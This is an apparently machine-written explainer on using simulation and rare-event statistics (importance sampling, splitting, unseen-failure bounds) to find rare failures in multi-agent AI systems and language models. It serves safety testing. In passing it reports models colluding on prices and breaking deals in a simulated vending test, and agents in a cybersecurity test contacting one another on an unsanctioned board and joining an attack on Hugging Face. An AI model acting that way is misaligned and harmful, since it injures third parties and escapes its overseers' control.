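# Synthetic interaction data for discovering rare failures in multi-agent AI systems

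## What synthetic interaction data are, and why rare failures call for them

Synthetic interaction data are records of exchanges among AI agents in a simulation rather than in real use. Developers and safety researchers produce them to learn how a group of agents behaves before it handles real customers, money or machinery. This work is still new. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind wrote that most safety evaluations analyse models in isolation. It and several other funders offered up to $10 million for research on interacting agents, including simulated marketplaces and other test environments.

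Rare failures are a major reason to generate synthetic interaction data. A harmful outcome can be so rare that an ordinary test will almost certainly miss it, yet still happen every day once a system runs millions of times.

### Agents, runs and logs

An agent is a program that chooses actions based on what it observes. Many current agents consist of a large language model and the software around it, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes as tools, communication protocols and memory. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether one organisation runs all of them or each has a different owner.

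A run is one pass of the system through a task. Its trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions, and an interaction log is a time-ordered record of one or more runs. The log usually omits part of the trajectory. Reid and colleagues recommend logging the state of the environment and the agents' actions, messages, stored memory and plans. They also warn that an agent's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its action, so even a detailed log can mislead.

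These simulations are related to an older method, agent-based modelling. A modeller specifies individual agents and their rules, and population-level patterns arise from the agents' interactions. The rules can be a few lines of code, or a language model can replace them.

The log below is invented. Three agents named Intake, Policy and Payments handle a refund for an online shop, and a fourth program plays the customer.

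| Time | Sender | Receiver | Message | Tool call | State change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Customer | Intake | The kettle arrived cracked; I want my $48 back | none | Case 771 opened | Open |
| 10:02:14 | Intake | Policy | Does case 771 qualify for a $48 refund? | Order lookup | none | Open |
| 10:02:19 | Policy | Intake | Yes, once the kettle is back in the warehouse | Policy search | Case marked "conditional" | Open |
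| 10:02:23 | Intake | Payments | Case 771 qualifies for a $48 refund | none | none | Open |
| 10:02:25 | Payments | Customer | Your $48 is on its way | Issue refund | $48 paid; case closed | Paid without a return |

Policy gave the right answer, and Payments acted properly on the message it received. Intake's message to Payments looks normal on its own, and a checker that examined each message separately would pass them all. A reader can find the fault only by comparing the message at 10:02:19 with the one at 10:02:23 and then looking at the payment.

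### Failures inside one agent and failures between agents

Many failures are visible in a single execution trace from one agent. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) reports a manual reading of 900 such traces from three models. The faults it lists include guessing an answer that a tool would have supplied, and reasoning correctly but then giving a wrong output.

Other failures need at least two agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed trajectories from tasks such as medical questions, coding and finance. Many failures emerged after the agents first saw one another's answers, when groups settled on a conclusion too early or suppressed a correct minority. Isolated mistakes in the first round were not the main problem. Because the collection contains only failed runs, it shows the mix of failures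 but not how often groups fail.

In a cascading error, one agent makes a mistake, the next takes it as a premise, and the damage grows along the chain. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, measured something close to this with 100 news articles. They had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, rewrite each article repeatedly in different styles, and asked it the same ten factual questions after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some of the decline may come from rewrites omitting details rather than adding falsehoods, but in either case an agent later in the chain no longer has the correct fact.

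Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act incompatibly. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each convention works among drivers who share it, so testing either model only with copies of itself would not have revealed the problem. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for cases where agents' goals differ but overlap, and the agents reach an outcome that some of them could have improved without making the others worse off.

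Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody outside the group. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, according to a study by Assad and colleagues that Hammond and colleagues cite. This evidence is indirect, since it consists of margins and not of any agreement between programs. A single station's log would not reveal collusion either, because it would contain only prices that respond to other prices. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models in simulated markets, cites earlier work for the claim that such coordination can arise even when every agent follows its local rules.

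Finally, a person can divide a harmful task among agents. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that weak models helped by a stronger model succeeded at harmful tasks more often than either kind did alone, even though the stronger model answered only harmless requests. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, uses the phrase "individually safe but collectively dangerous" for networks of this kind.

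### The arithmetic of exposure

Forty simulations were enough to expose the driving failure because it happened most of the time. Suppose instead that the refund failure has a probability of one in a million per run, and that the platform on which the shop operates goes through two million runs a day. That number of runs is the system's exposure. The expected number of failures per day is

2,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2.

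Now suppose that a careful developer tests the system with 10,000 runs before release. If the runs are independent, the probability that the test contains no failure at all is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.990.

So the test has a 99% chance of finding no failures, even though the system would fail about twice a day once deployed. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer would need roughly three million runs, about as many as the platform handles in a day and a half.

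Real runs may not be independent. Agents that run on the same language model can all fail on the same input, a pattern that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. Even then, a test of 10,000 runs has at least a 99% chance of finding no failures, because the chance of one or more failures can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 1%. After release, failures still average two a day over the long run, but clustering could bring months with few or no failures and then several hundred wrong payments in an afternoon, when some new kind of order triggers them.

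Three million runs with language models are expensive, and a failure ten times rarer would need thirty million. Simulation offers a cheaper way to find such failures because the tester controls the conditions. Suppose Policy attaches a condition to one approval in 1,000, and Intake drops the condition in one of every 1,000 such cases, which gives the one-in-a-million failure. If the tester makes every simulated approval conditional, the failure's frequency rises to one in 1,000, and the same 10,000 runs produce about ten examples. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues similarly recommend adversarial tests and deliberate interventions over many repetitions under normal conditions. However, someone must first think of varying the conditions on approvals.

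### Three uses of the same kind of data

People generate synthetic logs to discover failures that nobody has described, to estimate how often known failures occur, and to train or test detectors, which are programs that flag harmful trajectories. Each purpose requires different data, so a collection that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

For discovery, a single genuine example of a failure is a success. The tester can give the agents contradictory instructions, cut off their tools or add a malfunctioning agent, and the resulting situation can be as unusual as the tester likes, provided it could occur. However, the number of failures in the simulation can't be used to predict how many will occur outside it. If the agents drop ten conditions in 10,000 runs, the shop can't infer how many they will drop on a given day.

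To estimate how often a failure occurs, testers must define it in advance and know how the simulated conditions relate to the real ones. In the refund example, they can convert the ten failures into a real-world rate only if they know that one real approval in 1,000 is conditional. With only ten failures, the estimate still carries sampling error. And even if the shop knew precisely how often conditions are dropped, it would not learn about failures missing from its list.

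A detector needs many labelled examples of both harmful runs and harmless runs that resemble them. Developers often write the harmful runs into the simulation, so the detector may learn to recognise patterns in the script instead of the harm. Test results can also mislead when failures are much more common in the test set than in real use. If half the test runs are failures, a detector that catches 99% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary runs will be correct in 99 of every 100 alarms. On the platform with two failures among two million runs a day, the same detector would raise about two correct alarms and 20,000 false ones daily.

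### From specification to comparison with reality

The tester starts by writing a specification. Reid and colleagues say a simulation of a multi-agent system must contain four things: the environment, the agents, the infrastructure through which they communicate, and the controls on them, such as access rules and monitoring. The tester also has to decide, at least in outline, what would count as a failure. For the shop, one failure would be a payment on a case still marked "conditional".

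Next, the tester generates many runs from each starting point, because a language-model agent can respond differently to identical inputs. Some runs should follow normal conditions, and others should include faults or unusual requests. The tester should record which is which, because any later estimate depends on it.

A search through the logs can use fixed rules, human readers, or a judge, meaning a model or rule that labels a trajectory as harmful or not. A fixed rule would find the refund failure at once but miss a failure its author had never imagined, and human readers cannot get through a million logs. A language model can, but it makes mistakes, so Reid and colleagues advise checking its labels against a sample that people have annotated, and again whenever the system changes meaningfully.

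A flagged run is only a candidate failure. To confirm it, the tester reruns the case from the same starting point and checks whether the failure recurs and whether the simulation caused it, for instance because a simulated warehouse never registers returns. It helps to know which message triggered the failure, but this can be hard to determine in a long run with many agents. *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists tools for tracing a failure back to particular agents, interactions or chains of delegation among the work the foundation would like to fund.

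The last step, comparison with reality, tends to be the weakest. Reid and colleagues propose moving from simulation to an isolated test with realistic constraints, then to a small pilot, then to full deployment with monitoring. They note that a pilot can hide coordination failures because people watch it more closely than they will watch the finished system. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor to account for differences from deployment. This is sensible for common failures, but it doesn't help with rare failures that the simulation missed, because their observed rate is zero and multiplying it leaves it at zero.

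### What a simulation has to match

A tester can use the same models that a company will deploy and simulate only their surroundings. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, did this with Vending-Bench, in which models run simulated vending businesses. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for one simulated year. The models could e-mail each other, but only under assumed names, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. These were choices by real models, but because the street, customers and suppliers were simulated, the test doesn't establish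 how often the same models would fix prices in a real market.

Even when a test uses real models, its agents may still differ from the deployed ones. Reid and colleagues point out that changing a prompt's wording or adding one tool in effect creates a different agent. Simulated users are another likely source of error. A program playing a customer may explain its problem more clearly than an angry person would, and so never trigger the misunderstanding that leads to a failure. Simulated tools also tend to return clean, structured answers, without the timeouts and garbled output that real tools produce.

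Which agents can communicate with one another determines how far an error can travel. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which one adversarial image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with the network's size. The actual network may also differ from the one the designer planned. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone, so a simulation that followed the plan would have included no contact between them. But about 1,200 of them found one another through an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) and to Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, which took part in an outside investigation.

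Hammond and colleagues regard balancing fidelity and tractability as the fundamental challenge for such simulations. They suggest that in a restricted domain, smaller models trained to behave like the large ones might stand in for them. This would save money, but researchers would also need to check that the smaller models behave enough like the large ones.

The mix of tasks also has to match real use if the goal is to estimate a failure rate. In the refund example, the estimate of two wrong payments a day depends on the assumption that one real approval in 1,000 is conditional. If the true share is one in 100, the simulated runs look the same, but the platform makes 20 wrong payments a day.

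## How simulation estimates the probability of a rare event

The probabilities in the refund example were given, but in practice a tester has to estimate them by simulation. The statistics are easiest to follow in a case small enough to solve by hand.

An error enters a chain of three agents. Each agent should catch it, but passes it on with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The system fails if all three pass it on, so the probability of failure is

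0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. A tester who knew all this would not need a simulation. The example is useful because anyone can check each method's answer against the right one.

### Plain Monte Carlo

In plain Monte Carlo, the tester runs the simulation n times under normal conditions, counts the failures k, and reports k/n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole experiment it would average out to the true probability p. A single estimate typically differs from p by chance by about one standard error, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

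For a rare failure, the standard error means little until one compares it with p. An error of 0.00001 hardly matters if p is 0.1, but it is ten times the whole quantity if p is one in a million. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

Since np is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which would take the three agents 100 million runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an event with probability one in a billion requires about 100 billion runs.

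### When no run fails

Most tests of a practical size would find no failures in the three agents. The estimate k/n is then zero, and so is the standard error if the tester computes it from that estimate. Taken literally, these two zeros would mean that the system is certain never to fail.

A more useful question is how high p could be before a clean test became surprising. If the runs are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with small medical trials, sets this equal to the risk of error that the researcher will accept and solves for p. With a risk of 5%, the upper bound is

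p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Under an approximation called the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of failure-free runs needed: 29 to bound the rate below 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. A bound of one in a million takes about three million runs, as in the refund example.

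*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks such as AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A clean result on 520 independent prompts puts an upper bound of about 0.57% on the harm rate. In Kaur's example, a reader thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean result should cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts it only to about 44%. The benchmark therefore provides substantial evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones.

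### Importance sampling

A tester who can't do 100 million runs can use importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulation by a known amount and then corrects for that increase.

Write y for a complete trajectory and p(y) for its probability under normal conditions. The tester draws runs from altered conditions, the proposal distribution, under which the same trajectory has probability q(y). Let F(y) be 1 if the trajectory ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Then

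probability of failure = Σ p(y) F(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × F(y).

The left-hand sum is the average of F under normal conditions. The right-hand sum is an average under the altered conditions, with each failure counted as its weight, p(y)/q(y), instead of as 1. A failure that the proposal made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The tester therefore adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs.

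Because the two sums are equal, the estimate is unbiased for any proposal that can produce every failing trajectory possible under normal conditions. The support condition states this requirement formally, as q(y) being above zero wherever a real failure is possible. If the proposal can never produce one of these trajectories, the right-hand sum omits it, and no weighting can correct the omission.

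For the three agents, suppose the tester raises each probability of passing on the error from 0.01 to 0.5. Now one run in eight fails. Each failure has the weight

(0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008,

and one-eighth of 0.000008 is one in a million, as it should be. If 131 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is 131 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or 1.05 in a million. The relative standard error is √(7/1,000), about 8%, where 7 is the ratio of successes to failures. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 140 million runs to do as well.

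The tester could do better by setting all three probabilities to 1. Every run would then fail and have a weight of exactly one in a million, so a single run would give the answer. This is the ideal proposal because it produces only failures, in the same relative proportions as under normal conditions. In general its formula is q(y) = p(y)F(y) / (probability of failure), which contains the number the tester wants to find, so it can serve only as a target to approximate.

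Yang and colleagues show what missing the target costs. With n runs, of which the proposal makes a share r fail, the squared relative standard error is

[(1 − r) + D] / (rn).

D measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of the different failing trajectories. It is the chi-square divergence between the distribution of failures that would occur normally and the distribution that the proposal produces. With the three agents there is only one way to fail, so D is zero and making failures more common can only help. When a system can fail in many ways, a proposal that makes one of them more common and neglects the rest has a large D. Its estimate can be worse than plain Monte Carlo even though the simulation produces many failures. Owen (2018) says in his lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, that the method can make an intractable problem easy or give infinite variance.

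### Long runs and unstable weights

A language model writes a message one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and the probability of each token depends on everything before it, so real agents have no single setting for their chance of passing on an error. As Yang and colleagues point out, the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for every token, so small differences between the normal and altered models multiply.

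Suppose one agent makes 100 choices between two phrasings. Under normal conditions it picks each with probability 0.5, but the proposal happens to change the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 for every choice. Each choice multiplies the run's weight by 0.5/0.6 or 0.5/0.4. After 100 choices, some runs have far larger weights than others, so the average depends mostly on a few runs.

The usual gauge of this is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative:

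(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the phrasing example, 1,000 weighted runs give an estimate about as precise as 17 equally weighted runs would. If three agents each make 100 such choices, the tester would need more than 200,000 runs to match a single equally weighted one, even though none of the choices affects the failure. In a toy example the tester could leave the irrelevant ratios out of the product, but in a real conversation nobody knows which phrasings affect the next agent.

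The ratio is exactly 1 for any token from an unaltered model, even if the model is responding to something unusual. It therefore helps to alter only one agent, or only a few moments in the run. The tester also needs token probabilities from both the normal and the altered model. Yang and colleagues produce the altered model by changing the original's internal parameters, and during training they penalise it for departing too far from the original at each token.

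### Splitting

Splitting avoids weights of this kind. The agents behave normally throughout, and the tester starts more runs from situations that have already moved towards failure. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) sets out the procedure. The tester chooses a score for how close a run is to failure and sets several levels of that score. When a run reaches a new level, the tester saves its state, makes copies, and lets each copy continue with fresh randomness. A run ends once it can no longer fail.

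If a run splits into 100 copies, each copy gets a hundredth of the run's weight. More generally, the estimate is unbiased if the copies' weights add up, on average, to the weight of the run they came from. At the end, the tester adds up the weights of all copies that failed and divides by the number of original runs.

For the three agents, the natural score is the number of agents that have passed on the error. The counts below are invented but typical.

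| Agent | Cases it handles | Times it passes on the error | Copies of each survivor | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 103 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Second | 10,300 | 98 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Third | 9,800 | 101 | none | none |

The estimate is 101 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or 1.01 in a million. It is the product of three probabilities, each close to 0.01 and easy to measure with 10,000 trials.

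The splitting estimate has a relative standard error of about 17%. Reducing that to the 8% of importance sampling would take roughly 127,000 agent turns, whereas the 1,000 importance sampling runs used at most 3,000. Splitting is slower here, but it doesn't require token probabilities or an altered agent, which might fail differently from a normal one. Dean and Dupuis also note that splitting weights can't exceed 1, while importance weights have no upper limit.

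The number of copies must be chosen carefully. With 100 copies and a 1% chance of getting past the next agent, the number of surviving runs stays roughly constant. With 200 copies, it doubles at each level, so a system with 20 levels would end with about a million times as many runs as it started with. With 50 copies, it halves at each level, and most experiments would die out before reaching a failure. Dean and Dupuis treat the rapid growth in runs as the more troubling problem.

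The score is the harder requirement. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with the chance of getting at least three heads in eight flips of a coin that rarely lands heads. The number of heads so far is a reasonable score, but multiplying it by the number of flips left may be better, because one head after the first flip leaves a much better chance of reaching three than one head after the seventh.

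The best possible score would be the actual probability that the run will end in failure. Yang and colleagues observe that at the start of the run, this is the probability the tester is trying to estimate, so nobody can calculate it in advance. They give the difficult example of an agent that issues a combination of tool calls and deletes important data. The data are either gone or not, and there may be no obvious way to measure how close the agent is to deleting them.

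In the refund shop, a tester could give a run one point when Policy attaches a condition and a second point when Intake's message omits that condition. This scoring would work well, but only because the tester already knows how this failure happens.

### When the agents share a cause

So far the three agents have made their mistakes independently. Agents built on the same language model may not. Suppose they all read the same document, and with probability 0.001 its wording leads all three to misread it and pass on the error. Otherwise they behave as before. The probability of failure is now

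0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

about 1,000 times what it was.

Testing the agents one at a time would barely reveal the change, because each now passes on the error in about 1.1% of cases instead of 1%. A tester who multiplied the three agents' rates would estimate the system's failure probability at about 1.3 in a million, but the system fails once in a thousand runs.

*R-BED* advises against multiplying failure probabilities unless somebody has demonstrated that the failures are independent. If two controls fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 and nothing more is known, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. By the same reasoning, the separate tests of the three agents show only that the system fails in at most 1.1% of runs. Reliability engineers often draw shared causes explicitly. Budde and colleagues analyse fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures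 spread. One symbol in these trees stands for a trigger that disables several components at once, such as a connection that a group of network devices depends on.

Suppose the tester doesn't know about the misreading and uses the same proposal as before, which raises each agent's own chance of a mistake to 0.5 but leaves the chance of the misreading at 0.001. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will contain no misreading. In that case, the tester sees about 125 failures, all with the weight 0.000008, so the effective sample size among the failures is the full 125. The tester estimates the failure probability at one in a million, with a relative standard error of 8%.

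If the misreading appears in one run, that run has a weight of 1, because the proposal did not alter anything that caused the misreading. Its weight is 1,000 times the combined weight of the 125 other failures. The estimate jumps to about 0.001, and the effective sample size among the failures falls from 125 to about 1. These changes make the estimate look much worse although it is much better, so a tester who discards erratic results would discard the informative one.

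If the misreading were rarer, at one in 100,000, it would still make failure 11 times as likely as it is with independent mistakes, but 1,000 runs would miss it 99% of the time. A tester who knows about the shared misreading can include it in the proposal. Raising its probability from the original 0.001 to 0.5 gives a relative standard error of about 3% from 1,000 runs.

Splitting is better at finding a misreading that nobody suspected. Among 10,000 original runs, about ten would contain the one-in-a-thousand misreading. All ten get past the first agent, and their copies inherit the misreading, so they get past the second and third too. By the end there are about 100,000 failures, and the estimate is about right. But nearly all of these failures descend from ten runs, so the true relative standard error is about 32%, much larger than the number of failures suggests. If the misreading occurred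 in only one run in 100,000, there would be a 90% chance that none of the original 10,000 runs contained it, and splitting would have no misreading to copy.

### Failures that no run has shown

A tester can't detect this sort of mistake from the standard error. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove this using a system whose outcome depends on one random number. The number follows the standard bell curve, centred on zero, and the system fails if the number is very high or very low. The tester knows only that high values cause failures, and centres the proposal on those values.

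Suppose the system fails above 4 or below −3. The true probability of failure is about 1.4 in 1,000, nearly all of it from values below −3. A proposal centred on 4 produces such a value about once in 800 billion draws. The tester will almost certainly report about 3 in 100,000, which is 44 times too low, with a small standard error because the draws give similar results. The estimate is still unbiased, because a draw below −3 would carry a weight of at least 485 million, but that doesn't help a tester who makes 10,000 draws.

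The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either. Yang and colleagues note that it can stay high no matter how badly the proposal neglects a kind of failure that hasn't appeared, because the tester can compute it only from sampled runs. Dean and Dupuis likewise warn that importance sampling can be unstable in ways that don't show up until the tester has generated massive amounts of data.

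One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from normal conditions. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, shows that including the original distribution in the proposal caps the weights. If a tenth of the runs are normal, no weight can exceed 10. In the bell-curve example, about one draw in 7,400 would then fall below −3, so a test with 100,000 draws would find the neglected side. But the normal runs find an overlooked cause no faster than plain Monte Carlo would, so a cause with a probability of one in a million would still take millions of runs to find.

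The Good–Turing estimator, a classic method, can also estimate how much remains undiscovered. It uses the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. If 10,000 runs have produced four such kinds, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 4 in 10,000. If one-off kinds keep turning up, there are probably more to come.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for when to stop testing. A developer who checks an ordinary 95% bound after every run, and stops as soon as it looks good enough, will too often stop on a lucky streak. The paper's bound holds at all times at once, so the developer can check it as often as they like. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a Good–Turing bound with a simple correction for repeated checking. It covers the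 combined probability of all unseen kinds. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) instead bounds the probability of the most likely unseen kind, and that bound can look reassuring even when many unlikely kinds remain unseen.

Li and colleagues assume that runs are independent and, in the basic version, come from the same mix of tasks as real use. The method also requires a way to tell a new kind of failure from an old one. Even then, if none of the n runs has failed, every kind of failure is still unseen, so by the rule of three the bound can't be lower than about 3/n. A developer can use the method to show that 10,000 runs have found most of the failures users will commonly encounter, but not to determine whether a one-in-a-million failure exists.

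### Errors in the simulator

A standard error measures only how much the estimate would vary if the tester ran the same simulator again. More runs shrink it, but they don't make the simulator behave more like the real system. Kaur makes the same distinction for benchmarks, between having enough prompts and having prompts that represent real use.

The simulator's inputs are one source of error. Suppose the three agents are copies of one model, and the tester got the figure of 0.01 for each agent by giving that model 1,000 errors, of which it passed on ten. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Cubing the ends of that interval gives failure probabilities from about 0.1 to 6 in a million. The upper end is more than fifty times the lower, even though the input looked fairly well measured, and this uncertainty is much larger than the 8% from sampling.

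With importance sampling, the tester can explore this kind of uncertainty without new runs. If each agent's rate is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the same failures get the weight (0.02/0.5)³ instead of (0.01/0.5)³, and the estimate rises eightfold. The tester can report the resulting range of estimates next to the standard error.

Reweighting can't correct for a cause of failure that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator draws each agent's mistake independently, it leaves out misreadings that the agents share. It could then estimate a failure rate of one in a million when the real rate is one in a thousand, and even a billion runs would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

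## Experiments on rare outputs of language models

Researchers have tried these estimation methods on real language models, where a rare output can arise in two ways. The model may respond badly every time to an unusual input. It may also respond well to an ordinary input nearly every time but occasionally produce a harmful answer, because it picks its words partly at random. In the refund shop, Intake might misread every complaint that mentions two orders, or it might occasionally drop a condition it normally passes on.

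A tester can find the first kind of failure by varying the inputs, and needs only one answer to each. Finding the second kind requires sampling many answers to the same input. The experiments below all used one model at a time.

### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare inputs to three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a random string would make the model choose one particular token next. They always took the model's most probable next token, so chance played no part in the output. They used eight kinds of random string, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in no particular order.

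To measure the true token probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings from each input distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain Monte Carlo sampling would usually produce no instances of a given token.

Some of the methods used importance sampling. They measured how each part of the input affected the target token's score, and used those measurements to draw strings more likely to trigger it. Another method used only ordinary strings and recorded the model's activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. It split each record into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion combinations. Its estimate was the share of combinations that would produce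 the target token.

Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat plain Monte Carlo. The recombination method assumes that the two parts of a record vary independently, which may be false. Wu and Hilton remain interested in recombination because it doesn't need a triggering input, and importance sampling fails when nobody can find one.

### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

Real use involves both sources of rarity, since people send many different queries and the model answers each with some randomness. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore assigned each query an elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest tends to rise as more queries arrive. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast how far it would rise.

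They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It suggests a useful change of scale. If p is a query's elicitation probability, its score is

−log(−log p).

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once scores are high enough, a pattern called a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

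On this line, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and finds that the worst fails once in 10,000 attempts should therefore expect a million queries to include one that fails about once in 15.

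In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the work, the behaviour was one fixed harmful sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without sampling any answers. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The Gumbel method's forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

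The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecast was too low 72% of the time.

A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 answers per query and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But 100 answers are too few to measure an elicitation probability far below 1%, so this experiment covered a much less extreme range of probabilities.

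Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, and forecast the highest probability that any prompt would give the misaligned answer. The average error was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful.

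All these forecasts are for sets of queries at most 1,000 times larger than the test set and drawn from the same source. Neither condition is likely to hold for long after release. People find new uses for a model, and attackers change their queries when the old ones fail.

### Ten thousand answers to the same query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harm comes from randomness in how models generate answers. They gave five models 313 harmful queries from a public benchmark, none disguised to get past a model's safety training. Each model first answered by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It then answered every query 10,000 times with its normal randomness, and a judge model scored the answers for harm.

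| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with greedy decoding can't distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, and Phi-4 scores close to both. But after 10,000 answers, the Llama and Qwen models have given harmful answers to more than twice as many queries as Phi-4.

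Over so many answers, even a good judge could produce a result like this by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries would appear to have a harmful answer when none did. The judge seems to be more accurate than that, because even if all of Olmo's flagged answers were false alarms, it would be making only about two mistakes per 100,000 answers. False alarms would have to be about seven times as common to account for the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. So most of the increase is probably real, unless the judge is much more likely to wrongly flag Llama's answers than Olmo's.

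The experiment required more than 15 million answers. To reduce that number, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often. They kept the altered version close to the original by blending the two and by generating part of the text with the original. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the queries. With 1,000 answers per query, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

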